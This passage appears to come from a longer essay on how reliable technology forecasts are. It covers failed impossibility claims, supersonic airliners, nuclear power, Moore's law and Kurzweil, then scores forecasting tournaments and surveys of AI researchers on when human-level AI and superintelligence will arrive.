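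The Ingenia theorem, on learning human behaviour from data, is more like Abbe's limit than the ban on perpetual motion, because engineers may not have to meet its conditions. The common view that current methods can't produce superintelligence may well be correct, but it gives little reason to expect that no method ever will.

Such judgements can still be good evidence about when a technology will arrive. In 1960 Bar-Hillel had excellent reasons to deny that high-quality machine translation was "10-inevitable", and it did not arrive for decades. He was wrong to extend a judgement about the programs of his time to every imaginable program.

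### Why the anecdotes give no failure rate

Failed predictions of impossibility make better stories than correct ones, so people retell them more often. Suppose experts have made 1,000 such predictions, of which 50 failed, and that people retell half of the failures but only one in a thousand of the correct predictions. We would hear about 25 failures and one correct prediction. If 500 had failed, we would hear about 250 failures and probably no more than one correct prediction. Nearly every famous prediction would be a failure whether the true failure rate was 5% or 50%. A list made up almost entirely of failures is therefore about equally probable under both rates, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1 and it is little evidence for one rate over the other.

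Newcomb's articles contain examples of both kinds. He ridiculed an attempt, paid for by Congress, to make rain in Texas by setting off explosives in the sky, and the explosions produced no convincing rain. He also dismissed a plan for a balloon that would float because its thin, rigid shell had no air inside, on the ground that no known substance could withstand the pressure. Nobody has yet built a vacuum balloon that flies. Yet people remember his mistake about the flying machine, which *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* retold in *Scientific American* only a few years after he made it.

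People can use the same anecdote to support almost any claim. *Historical Perspective* retells it on a website about a supposed perpetual motion wheel. If Newcomb's error were good evidence that superintelligence is possible, it would be equally good evidence that the wheel works.

Timing makes the problem worse. A claim that a technology is impossible can be proved wrong on a particular day, as on 17 December 1903, when the Wright brothers flew, but no single day can prove it right. To estimate how often such claims fail, researchers would have to collect them before anyone knew the outcomes, as some studies of forecasts do. The anecdotes do show that eminent people with detailed arguments have been wrong, so an expert's word alone should not reduce the probability of a technology to zero.

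### Clarke's explanation

In *Profiles of the Future* (1962), the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke attributed such mistakes to failures of nerve and failures of imagination. In a failure of nerve, the forecaster has all the relevant facts but won't accept the conclusion they support. In a failure of imagination, the forecaster doesn't allow for a decisive fact that is still undiscovered. Newcomb's prediction is a clear example of the first, and Rutherford's, made five years before the discovery of fission, is an example of the second. Clarke also proposed the rule that a distinguished but elderly scientist is almost certainly right when calling something possible and very probably wrong when calling something impossible.

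The idea of a failure of nerve is useful because people can check for one in advance. In 1903, anyone who knew of Lilienthal's landings and Langley's model could have found the flaws in Newcomb's argument. A failure of imagination is visible only afterwards, and anyone can answer a claim of impossibility by saying that an undiscovered fact might overturn it, as inventors of perpetual motion machines do. Woolley doesn't fit either category well, since he misjudged what a government would pay for. Clarke's phrase "very probably wrong" implies a failure rate, which he could not have estimated from a collection that contained only failures.

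Optimistic predictions about technology have also been wrong. In 1969 Clarke expected reusable boosters and refuelling in orbit to have their full impact "by the turn of the century". Companies could not land boosters and fly them again cheaply until the late 2010s.

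## Past predictions that a technology was certain to come

Rutherford called atomic power moonshine in 1933, and in 1954 the head of the US Atomic Energy Commission expected it to make household electricity meters unnecessary. Both were wrong. A list of failed predictions, whether optimistic or pessimistic, can't show how often such predictions fail, but the causes of failure are easier to establish. Those causes matter here because superintelligence could be possible and widely expected, and still not arrive.

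### Supersonic fleets and a thousand reactors

At an airline industry conference in 1967, forecasters predicted a market for 1,250 supersonic airliners between 1972 and 1978. According to FlightGlobal, the industry took this demand for granted because faster airliners had always sold well. The British Aircraft Corporation, which was developing Concorde with a French partner, expected to sell at least 250. The partners built 20, of which 14 went into airline service, and Concorde was retired in 2003 without a successor.

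Concorde showed that supersonic passenger flight was possible, flying at twice the speed of sound for 27 years. The main problem was cost. Concorde burned about as much fuel crossing the Atlantic as a Boeing 747 but carried about a quarter as many passengers, and the price of oil quadrupled in 1973 and 1974. The United States made matters worse by banning civil supersonic flight over land to protect people from sonic booms. Around 1980, the Office of Technology Assessment's *Advanced High-Speed Aircraft* still estimated that airlines might buy about 400 improved models if someone could make them profitable and environmentally acceptable, but nobody did. Smithsonian magazine's *Why We Don't Have an SST* blames politics and entrenched business interests more than economics. The ban was certainly political, but fuel would have cost just as much without it.

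Boeing expected supersonic aircraft to take over passenger travel, and it designed the 747 partly with that in mind. It made the main deck wide enough for two shipping containers side by side so that the aircraft could later carry freight. The wide deck also turned out to be a cheap way to carry people, and the 747 outcompeted supersonic aircraft for passengers.

In 1954 Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, told science writers that their children would have electricity "too cheap to meter". Defenders of nuclear power have since argued that he meant fusion, then a secret programme. In the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Too Cheap to Meter*, the historian Thomas Wellock finds no support for this in Strauss's papers. When a reporter asked about "atomic piles", meaning fission reactors, a few days after the speech, Strauss repeated the prediction and said he hoped to live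 to see it come true. A year later he called fusion a very long-range prospect.

People in the industry saw the flaw immediately. The president of a Cleveland electricity company called the idea a myth, because fuel made up only a small part of a customer's bill. If fuel is a fifth of the bill, free fuel lowers the bill by a fifth, and the customer still pays for power stations and wires.

The commission's official forecasts were more careful but also wrong. In 1972 it expected the United States to have between 825 and 1,500 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2000 (Gielecki and Hewlett, *Commercial Nuclear Electric Power in the United States*, 1994). A large reactor supplies about one gigawatt, so this would have required roughly a thousand reactors. Actual capacity in 2000 was 98 gigawatts, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences.

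The forecast was twelve times too high, and much of the error came from overestimating demand. American electricity use had been growing about 7% a year, which would have multiplied it by 6.6 between 1972 and 2000, but it only roughly doubled. That accounts for about a threefold error. Most of the rest came from construction costs, scarce capital and changes in regulation. Davis (2019), in *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6*, quotes the commission's 1974 account, which called the fall in demand and the shortage of capital "entirely unexpected". By the end of September 1974, utilities had deferred 70 reactors and cancelled nine. They never finished any of the reactors they ordered between 1974 and 1978, so the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 cannot have started the decline.

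Officials were slow to stop relying on the trend. According to Oak Ridge National Laboratory, in 1975 they cut their lowest estimate for 2000 from 850 gigawatts to 625, which was still more than six times too high.

### Technologies that came late

In 1970 the telephone company AT&T launched the Picturephone, a desk telephone with a screen and camera, in Pittsburgh. It charged businesses $160 a month for the first set and expected 100,000 sets to be in use by 1975. The service never reached 500 subscribers. A video call used about as much long-distance capacity as a hundred voice calls, which kept the price high, and the few subscribers had hardly anyone to call. Video calls became common in the 2000s and 2010s, once people had bought computers, phones and broadband connections for other reasons. This pattern fits Bostrom's completion conjecture, in which general progress makes a neglected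 technology so easy that somebody eventually supplies it.

General Motors showed a model of America in 1960, with automatically controlled cars, at the 1939 New York World's Fair. In 2012 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said ordinary people would be able to use self-driving cars within five years. In 2019 Elon Musk expected more than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road the following year, but there were none in 2020. The Google offshoot Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in part of Phoenix in 2020, and has since expanded to other cities.

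The difficulty with driverless cars was mostly technical. A car that handles ordinary traffic well may still fail in situations that arise once in a million miles, and such rare failures are hard even to measure. American drivers cause about 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles. A driverless fleet would have to cover about 270 million miles without a single death before anyone could be 95% confident that it was no more deadly than human drivers.

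In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that people would learn to release fusion energy in a controlled way within two decades. In December 2022, an American laser experiment released 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy from a fuel pellet that had received 2.05 megajoules of laser light, but the lasers had drawn about 300 megajoules from the grid. No commercial fusion power station is running yet.

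Fusion is physically possible, since it powers the Sun, but engineering problems and a lack of money have held back its use on Earth. A 1976 US government plan gave different dates for a demonstration plant depending on the budget, and at the lowest budget it expected no plant at all. Actual spending later fell below even that level. The plan's dates may have been too optimistic, but the funding they depended on was never provided. Donovan (2025), a long-standing supporter of fusion, writes in *What Happens When 'Superintelligence' Doesn't Appear in a Few Months?* that the promises about superintelligence are familiar, especially the assurance that utopia is one more round of investment away.

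### Moore's projection

In April 1965 Gordon Moore, research director of the chip company Fairchild Semiconductor, published a forecast in the magazine *Electronics*. Putting more components on a chip lowers the cost of each component, until the chip becomes so complicated that too many copies are faulty. Moore observed that the number of components per chip that gave the lowest cost per component had doubled about every year and had reached 50 or 60. He predicted that ten more doublings would bring it to about 65,000 by 1975.

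The most complex chips of 1975 came within about a factor of two of that figure. Moore then slowed the forecast to a doubling every two years, which held up well. Intel's first microprocessor had 2,300 transistors in 1971, and Nvidia's Blackwell processor of 2024 has 208 billion across two joined pieces of silicon, which amounts to 26 doublings in 53 years.

Moore had several advantages over the people who forecast supersonic fleets. He predicted a quantity that engineers could measure, looked only ten years ahead, and knew how they would achieve the next few doublings. Each doubling also lowered the price for customers, whereas each increase in speed beyond ordinary jets raised ticket prices.

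### Dates for machine intelligence

Forecasts of runaway progress are older than computers. In *A Law of Acceleration* (1904), the American historian Henry Adams noted that the useful power people got from coal had doubled about every ten years since 1840. He thought that if progress continued at that rate, every American alive in 2000 would know how to control unlimited power. A century of such doublings would have meant a thousandfold increase, but world coal output grew only about sixfold. Adams allowed that progress might slow, writing that a mind that grew like a vegetable would reach its limits.

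Adams tried to be more precise in a 1909 essay reprinted in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma*. He divided history into phases, each lasting a number of years equal to the square root of the length of the one before. The mechanical phase had lasted 300 years, from 1600 to 1900. The electric phase would last about 17.5 years and the next phase about four, which would bring thought "to the limit of its possibilities" in 1921. If the mechanical phase ended in 2000 instead, thought would reach that limit in about 2025.

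These dates change with the unit of time used to calculate them, so the rule cannot be a real law of history. The mechanical phase lasted 3,600 months. The square root of 3,600 is 60, so the next phase would have lasted 60 months, or five years, and thought would have reached its limit in 1905, before Adams wrote the essay. If the calculation is done in centuries, the same rule gives 2205.

The first AI researchers could extrapolate from working machines. Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. In a 1960 essay, reprinted in his 1965 book, he wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do "any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser (2016), who tracked down many early forecasts for Open Philanthropy, doubts that Simon meant human-level AI, because Simon went on to say that people would keep a comparative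 advantage in rough physical environments and in face-to-face services.

That context softens Simon's prediction less than Muehlhauser suggests, because people can have a comparative advantage even if machines are better at everything. They have it in the work where machines outperform them by the smallest margin. Simon's date was badly wrong, but he was right about which kinds of work would resist automation longest.

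Some famous predictions may not have been made as reported. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, and researchers who had met the reporter accused him of inventing other quotations. Minsky later said he had agreed with his colleague John McCarthy, who estimated between four and four hundred years.

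I. J. Good changed his predicted date for superintelligence several times. In 1962 he guessed that the intelligence explosion would come in 1978, at a cost of about $500 million. In 1965 he thought an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built within the twentieth century, and in 1970 he predicted it would arrive in 1994, give or take ten years.

In a 1993 paper for NASA, Vernor Vinge predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. Because AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for decades, he gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. Fisher and Severini point out that the paper also introduced an argument about human behavior, that competitors would do anything to get such a machine first.

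### Kurzweil's cascade of S-curves

Ray Kurzweil predicts human-level AI by 2029 and, in 2045, a "Singularity" in which human and machine intelligence merge. He accepts that no single technology improves exponentially forever. Its performance usually follows an S-curve, such as

y = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

Here L is the ceiling, k sets the curve's steepness, and t₀ is when performance reaches half the ceiling. Kurzweil argues that as one technology levels off, another with a higher ceiling takes over, so that performance across the series keeps growing exponentially. In computing, electromechanical calculators gave way to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and then integrated circuits.

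Successive S-curves add up to steady growth if each new technology arrives on schedule. If each one improves performance 100-fold and a successor takes over every 20 years, performance grows about 26% a year. If a successor takes 40 years, growth falls to 12% a year over that period, and if none arrives, growth stops. S-curves by themselves give no reason to expect a successor, so the argument depends on the record of past ones. Computing has a good record, with four transitions in a century. Passenger transport also had a good record, moving from horses to trains, propeller aircraft and jets, but the next transition failed, and airliners today fly no faster than they did around 1960.

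Theodore Modis, a persistent critic of Kurzweil, thinks Kurzweil has mistaken the middle of one large S-curve for exponential growth. According to Fisher and Severini, Kurzweil replies that he and Modis disagree only about when the curve will level off. Past data can hardly settle this. When an S-curve has reached a tenth of its ceiling, it is only 10% below the exponential curve it resembled at the start. Errors in historical data could easily hide a gap that small.

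Kurzweil also extends the pattern back to the Big Bang by listing turning points such as the origin of life, the first humans, farming, printing and the computer. The gaps between these events shrink towards the present. But people know more about recent history and divide it more finely. If somebody lists events from 160, 80, 40 and 20 years ago, each gap is half the one before, and if the halving continues, infinitely many events will have happened by today. Anyone who chose events this way in 1500 would have found history accelerating towards 1500.

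Kurzweil answers that he combined fifteen lists by different compilers. That rules out one compiler's quirks as the explanation, but not a bias towards recent events, which compilers living at about the same time would share. Modis, whose research supplied much of the data, rejects Kurzweil's conclusion.

The date of 2045 comes from trends in computing, which are better evidence because they involve a measured quantity, and predictions based on them can be checked. In 2005 Kurzweil expected that by around 2020 $1,000 would buy 10¹⁶ calculations a second, his figure for one brain. In 2020 a graphics card at about that price performed about 3 × 10¹³ calculations a second at ordinary precision, around 300 times fewer. It could do several times more at the low precision that AI uses, but even if that reduced the shortfall to fifty-fold, closing it would take almost ten years at 50% growth a year.

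His date for human-level AI, 2029, has held up better than his date for the hardware and no longer looks too early. If he is right, it will be in large part because of better algorithms and enormous spending, which his price curves did not include.

### Right direction, wrong date

Several of these forecasters correctly expected machines to take over more and more intellectual work, but they were wrong about how long it would take.

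| Forecast | Expected wait | Actual wait |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Self-driving cars (General Motors, 1939) | 21 years | 81 years |
| Computer as chess champion (Simon, 1957) | 10 years | 40 years |
| Machines able to do any human work (Simon, 1960) | 20 years | 66 years so far |
| Ultraintelligent machine (Good, 1970) | 14–34 years | 56 years so far |
| Means to create superhuman intelligence (Vinge, 1993) | up to 30 years | 33 years so far |

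In both cases where the wait has ended, it lasted about four times as long as expected. Applying the same factor to today's forecasts would be a mistake, because these predictions are famous partly for being wrong, and some recent forecasts of AI progress have been too slow.

In 1959, Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would more likely than not arrive within a century, and that if it did, it would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1.5. The resulting range of 13 to 30 years was far too narrow, but its arrival by 2059 looks very likely. Good deserves credit for predicting that it would arrive, but not for his estimate of when. Readers could not judge these two forecasts separately if he had simply called the machine inevitable.

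A missed deadline should also lower confidence in the reasoning behind the prediction. Muehlhauser quotes a history of AI according to which many early researchers believed that a program that mastered chess would have captured the core of human intelligence. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997 but could do nothing else. AI's recent success came mainly from networks that learn from data, so it does little to support the reasoning about chess, even though those researchers were right to expect machines to become more capable.

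Correctly predicting that machines would keep improving was also easier than it sounds, because they would have improved even if they were heading for a plateau. Such a prediction may also be useless to someone who needs to know when a technology will arrive. AT&T was right that video calls would come, but it lost a fortune by investing in them too early.

### Forecasts that help cause their own fulfilment

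Moore's projection came true partly because the industry organised itself around it. A new generation of chips needs new lithography machines, chemicals and design software together, and no supplier wants to have its part ready years before the others. From the 1990s, American chipmakers, and later an international group, published roadmaps that listed target component sizes and the year each part of the process had to be ready. Any company that expected its rivals to keep to the schedule had to keep to it as well. Moore later called his law a self-fulfilling prophecy.

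However, a shared belief that a trend would continue was not always enough to sustain it. Around 2000, Intel expected its processors to run at 10 gigahertz within a few years. It still had the same engineers, customers and rivals, but faster chips ran too hot, and engineers could no longer reduce the heat by lowering the voltage because the tiny transistors leaked current. Intel cancelled a 4-gigahertz model in 2004, and the fastest desktop processors now reach only about 6 gigahertz.

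O'Sullivan, in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (2025), argues that technology companies are engaged in a "manufacture of inevitability". Investors fund these companies because they hear that AGI is near, researchers join the companies that have the money, and governments hesitate to regulate their national champions. Other kinds of AI research lose funding. The future then comes to resemble the prediction, accurate or not, because the prediction attracted resources.

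The account of money and talent is convincing, since investors who expected AI to stall would have little reason to spend on this scale. O'Sullivan's history is less reliable. He writes that researchers have promised human-level AI "in a couple of decades" since the mid-twentieth century, but Muehlhauser found that such promises peaked between 1956 and 1973. Muehlhauser also found that few experts after that period expected human-level AI in the medium term, and that the next boom, in the 1980s, was mainly about narrow commercial programs.

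Supersonic airliners and nuclear reactors also show that belief in a technology is not enough to make it succeed. Confidence raised the initial money for both, but costs and demand decided the outcome. The United States entered the supersonic race partly out of fear of losing. In 1963 the head of its aviation agency warned that the country would lose prestige without such an aircraft, according to an official history published by the State Department, but Congress stopped funding the project in 1971. American utilities ordered an average of 23 reactors a year between 1965 and 1973, Gielecki and Hewlett report, and later cancelled many of them.

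If O'Sullivan is right, the unconditional claim is weaker, because the outcome depends on investors' confidence, which they could lose. The conditional claim is largely unaffected, since it already assumes that the work continues. If funding collapsed and AI kept improving at nearly the same rate in universities and small companies, that would show that progress depends less on belief in the prophecy than O'Sullivan thinks.

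## Studies that score forecasts, and surveys of experts

Some researchers have scored every item on lists of past predictions, including the dull ones. This gives a success rate, which we can't get from famous anecdotes.

### Scoring whole lists

In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed one hundred technical innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. The list included two-way pocket phones, human hibernation lasting months, and artificial moons to light large areas at night. Richard Albright asked a panel to judge every item for *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002). The panel found that fewer than half had arrived on time. If "very likely" meant a probability of 80% or more, Kahn and Wiener were badly overconfident. But about 80% of their forecasts in computing and communications came true, which Albright attributed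 to long trends of falling cost and rising performance.

Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti found a similar difference in *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon* (2018). They had experts compare forecasts from the 1990s about the military technology of 2020 with what had appeared, using only open sources. The experts rated overall accuracy as quite high. Forecasts about gathering and processing information were much more accurate than forecasts about technologies with physical effects, such as weapons.

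Both results mildly favour the conditional claim, since AI runs on computers. However, a pocket phone needed only cheaper and smaller versions of parts that engineers already understood. In 1967 nobody knew how to build a machine that thinks as well as a person, and nobody could have learned how from falling prices alone.

Science-fiction writers did about as well as Kahn and Wiener. In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, discussed a study in which the consultancy Arb Research scored predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Excluding ambiguous cases and near misses, 44% of Asimov's predictions were correct, 47% of Clarke's and 24% of Heinlein's, for a combined 165 out of 383 (43%). The combined rate would be 52% if the 69 excluded predictions were all counted as correct, and 37% if they were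 all counted as wrong. Karnofsky concluded that the record gives no strong reason to dismiss long-range forecasts.

The programmer Dan Luu disagreed and thought the grading had been too generous. In *Futurist prediction methods and accuracy* (2022), Luu scored the predictions of several well-known futurists and put Ray Kurzweil's accuracy at about 7%. Kurzweil had graded 147 of his own predictions for 2009 and called 86% of them correct. The two sets of predictions differ somewhat, but most of the gap must come from the grading. For instance, whether a prediction that most people will wear computers is correct depends on whether a phone in a pocket counts.

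The choice of forecasters matters too. Luu mostly scored professional futurists who made predictions on a wide range of subjects, while many of the forecasters in Kott and Perconti's study wrote about their own field.

We also can't tell much about skill from a success rate unless we know how hard the predictions were. Getting 43% right would be poor for yes-or-no questions with even odds, but remarkable for detailed descriptions of inventions fifty years away. A fair score also requires probabilities that the forecasters wrote down at the time. Muehlhauser's 2019 review, *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, found very little usable evidence, because most old forecasts were too vague to judge and few came with a stated level of confidence. Muehlhauser concluded that we don't yet know how well people can forecast ten or more years ahead. That seems right, given that the same man's success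 rate can be scored as 7% or 86%.

### Old dates for human-level AI

Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 257 predictions about AI in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. More than a third expected it 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made, and experts' dates were similar to everyone else's. Predictions that had already failed were also similar to those whose dates had not yet passed.

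If forecasters were responding to real signs of progress, the wait they predict should shrink as human-level AI gets closer. A predicted wait that is always about twenty years gives no information about the date. But people who expect human-level AI in two hundred years have little reason to publish a prediction, so the pattern may partly reflect who chose to publish. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the forecasts in a similar collection came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists who emerged in the 1990s, and people whom one interviewer had questioned in 2011 and 2012.

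A 1972 survey avoids some of that selection because the AI researcher Donald Michie asked his respondents for a date. He polled 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field. By Muehlhauser's account, 27% expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years and another 32% within 20 to 50 years. Fifty years ran out in 2022, so about three in five respondents were too early. The other two in five answered "more than 50 years", which has no upper limit, so they may still turn out to have been too cautious or too bold.

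### Forecasts of recent progress

In 2022, 169 people took part in a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity. Some were experts on the threats, and others were "superforecasters", who had been unusually accurate in earlier contests. The organisers have scored 38 of the tournament's 172 questions so far, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Both groups underestimated how fast AI would progress. Four of the scored questions concerned AI test scores and a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025. On average, the experts had given the actual outcomes of these four questions a probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters 9.7%. The superforecasters had given the Olympiad result a probability of 2.3%.

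The same people were too optimistic about green technology. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts expected machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air to remove 0.60 million tonnes that year, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the machines removed 0.01 million. Experts were more optimistic than superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Across all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

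Individual forecasters also failed to beat either of two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The median forecast did better than the typical individual, but no better than the trend line. This supports extending trends over two or three years, but is much weaker support for extending them over thirty, since American electricity demand and airliner speeds both followed steady trends that eventually ended.

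A group with stronger views on AI did better. AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) describes a survey that asked 421 people, between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, where AI would stand at the end of 2025. Half of them expected machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI later compared the group's median forecasts with the results.

| Measure | At the time of the survey | Forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
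| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
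| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasts for benchmarks were mostly close. OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, which raised the best FrontierMath score to 24%, so some respondents had a smaller increase to predict than the table suggests. The overestimate for SWE-bench Verified may not have been much of a mistake, because OpenAI's later audit found serious flaws in about 82 of the 500 problems. A model that couldn't pass any of those would have scored at most 84%.

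The forecasts were least accurate on revenue. The survey gave respondents a starting figure that was several months old, but Epoch AI calculates that even if revenue had tripled every year from the correct figure, it would have reached only $19.2 billion. The respondents also expected far more public concern than there was. They had good data on past test scores but much less on how quickly AI affects society, and their forecasts of test scores were correspondingly more accurate.

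*Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, October 2026) compares forecasts with AI progress over the previous 18 months. As a member of a forecasting panel in August 2025, Todd had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. It reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, Todd had predicted 23% by the end of 2026, but AI had already reached 53% by the end of 2025. Most of the other panel members, including the superforecasters, had expected even less progress than Todd.

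Todd gives two reasons for the misses. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so Todd often chose a number halfway between the faster trend and the older one. Todd also thought about scores in percentage points, although a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%.

Forecasts about mathematics were even further off. In December 2024, the median AI researcher in a survey of more than a thousand expected AI to solve an open problem of the stature of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. Todd reports that AI solved one of the Millennium problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, in September 2026, 28 years earlier than expected. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium problem, followed in November. Todd had put the chance of such a result by the end of 2027 at 7%.

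Progress has been slower than some forecasts predicted. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, has AI going from fully automated programming to superintelligence during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, two of its creators, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), estimated that the measurable quantities had moved at 65% of the predicted pace. They later revised this to about 75%, at which a predicted year of progress takes 16 months. But the scenario underestimated income. It had the largest AI company earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, while by Todd's figures Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

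### What AI researchers expect

Surveys of experts cover human-level AI and superintelligence directly, but nobody can score the answers yet. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) polled four groups in 2012 and 2013. They asked when there would be a 50% chance of machines able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". They then asked respondents to assume such machines existed and estimate the chance that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within 30 years.

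| Group | Replies | Median year for a 50% chance | Median chance of superintelligence within 30 years after that level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 60% |
| Conferences on AGI | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 90% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 2050 | 55% |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 50% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2040 | 75% |

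In the bottom row, which people often quote as the view of AI experts, 72 of the 170 replies came from people who had attended conferences devoted to AGI. These respondents were much more confident than the rest. The most-cited researchers put the chance of superintelligence within 30 years of human-level AI at 50%.

Low response rates add more doubt. Of the 100 highly cited authors surveyed, 29 replied, and about 15 of those gave 2050 or an earlier year. If all 100 had replied, the number giving such a year could have been anywhere from about 15 to 86. The extremes are unlikely, but people who think the question is silly are probably less inclined to answer it.

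Combining the answers to the two questions gives a rough estimate for superintelligence. A 50% chance of human-level machines by 2040 and a 75% chance of superintelligence within 30 years after that imply at least a 38% chance of superintelligence by 2070. The most-cited authors' figures give at least 25% by 2080. Multiplying medians isn't strictly valid, and Müller and Bostrom's description of superintelligence is less demanding than one that requires outdoing large groups of experts. Still, by these figures, respondents thought superintelligence quite likely but far from certain.

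The respondents also had to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption", so their answers are about something close to the conditional claim. Those answers can't support the unconditional claim, which respondents weren't asked about.

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run larger surveys of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists 352 participants in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024. The 2023 response rate was about 15%. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports a check for bias, which found that most groups of researchers had replied at similar rates. This is reassuring about the groups the team could identify, but people of the same age and country can still differ in how seriously they take the subject.

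The 2023 forecasts depended heavily on how the questions were worded. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would outperform people at every possible task by 2047, and a 50% chance that every occupation would be fully automatable by 2116. The dates are 69 years apart, even though an occupation is a collection of tasks, so machines that could do every task better could also do every job.

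In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) explain the later date for occupations by saying that full automation also requires businesses to adopt the machines, but the question was about whether occupations *could* be automated. A likelier explanation is that "every task" makes people think of tasks in general, while "every occupation" makes them think of nurses, plumbers and judges. Sarma and colleagues add that different framings of a single definition can move the date by 10 to 15 years.

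Forecasts can change greatly when the question is stricter. In a poll of 123 people at a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College, 41% thought machines would need more than fifty years to simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said they never would. Six years later, Müller and Bostrom got a median of 2040. They surveyed different groups, and they also asked about machines that could do most jobs, which doesn't require reproducing every aspect of a human mind.

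The results also depend on how analysts combine the answers. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, the median year for a 50% chance was 2040, but the mean was 2081, because respondents could enter any year up to 5000 and none before 2012. Both figures exclude the 4% of respondents who answered "never". At the 90% level, 16.5% gave that answer. AI Impacts instead fits a smooth probability curve to each person's answers and then merges the curves. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that each step requires several judgement calls. A change of a few years between two surveys may therefore not reflect any change in experts' views.

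The recent change was larger than that. Mowshowitz's *AI Impacts Survey* quotes the forecasts for when machines will be better than people at every task: 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey. The expected wait fell from 45 years to 38, then to 24. The predicted date had stopped moving later as the years passed, as it should if the forecasts reflect real progress, but 24 years is also well within the range that Armstrong and Sotala found people giving in every decade.

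These dates are already old, since researchers gave the 2047 figure in October 2023, before most of the progress that Todd reviewed. Sarma and colleagues report that prediction markets and models based on computing trends now centre on the 2030s, and that some leaders of AI companies expect AGI within one to four years. Sarma and colleagues think the shift is more credible because several independent methods show it. The methods seem less independent than they suggest, because survey respondents, market traders and modellers all read about the same new systems, and one year of impressive results could shift all their forecasts.

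### Why surprise at test scores proves little about superintelligence

Even if nearly everyone underestimated AI between 2022 and 2026, the scored forecasts only partly support the people who expect superintelligence soon. If we treat the four AI outcomes in the 2022 tournament as independent, their combined probability was about 65 times as high under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. But the outcomes weren't independent, since better models raised all four results together, and the largest ratio for any single outcome was only about 4. Even a ratio of 4 is a decent reason to trust the AI experts more about test scores over the next few years.

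Epoch AI split the 421 respondents by when they expected machines that could do everything better than people. Those who said 2030 or earlier tended to predict higher benchmark scores, but the two groups were about equally accurate, with the later group very slightly ahead. This isn't a reason to trust both groups equally about superintelligence, because people who disagree about that can still agree about next year's scores. Eli Lifland, a co-creator of *AI 2027*, and the AI researcher Ege Erdil disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive, largely because they disagree about what a high score implies about an AI's ability to do real work.

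The 2022 tournament's organisers also compared each person's accuracy on the resolved questions with that person's estimates of long-term risks, and found correlations close to zero. This evidence is indirect, because the estimates were about catastrophes rather than arrival dates, but it suggests that we can't use a good record over three years to decide whose view of the next seventy to believe.

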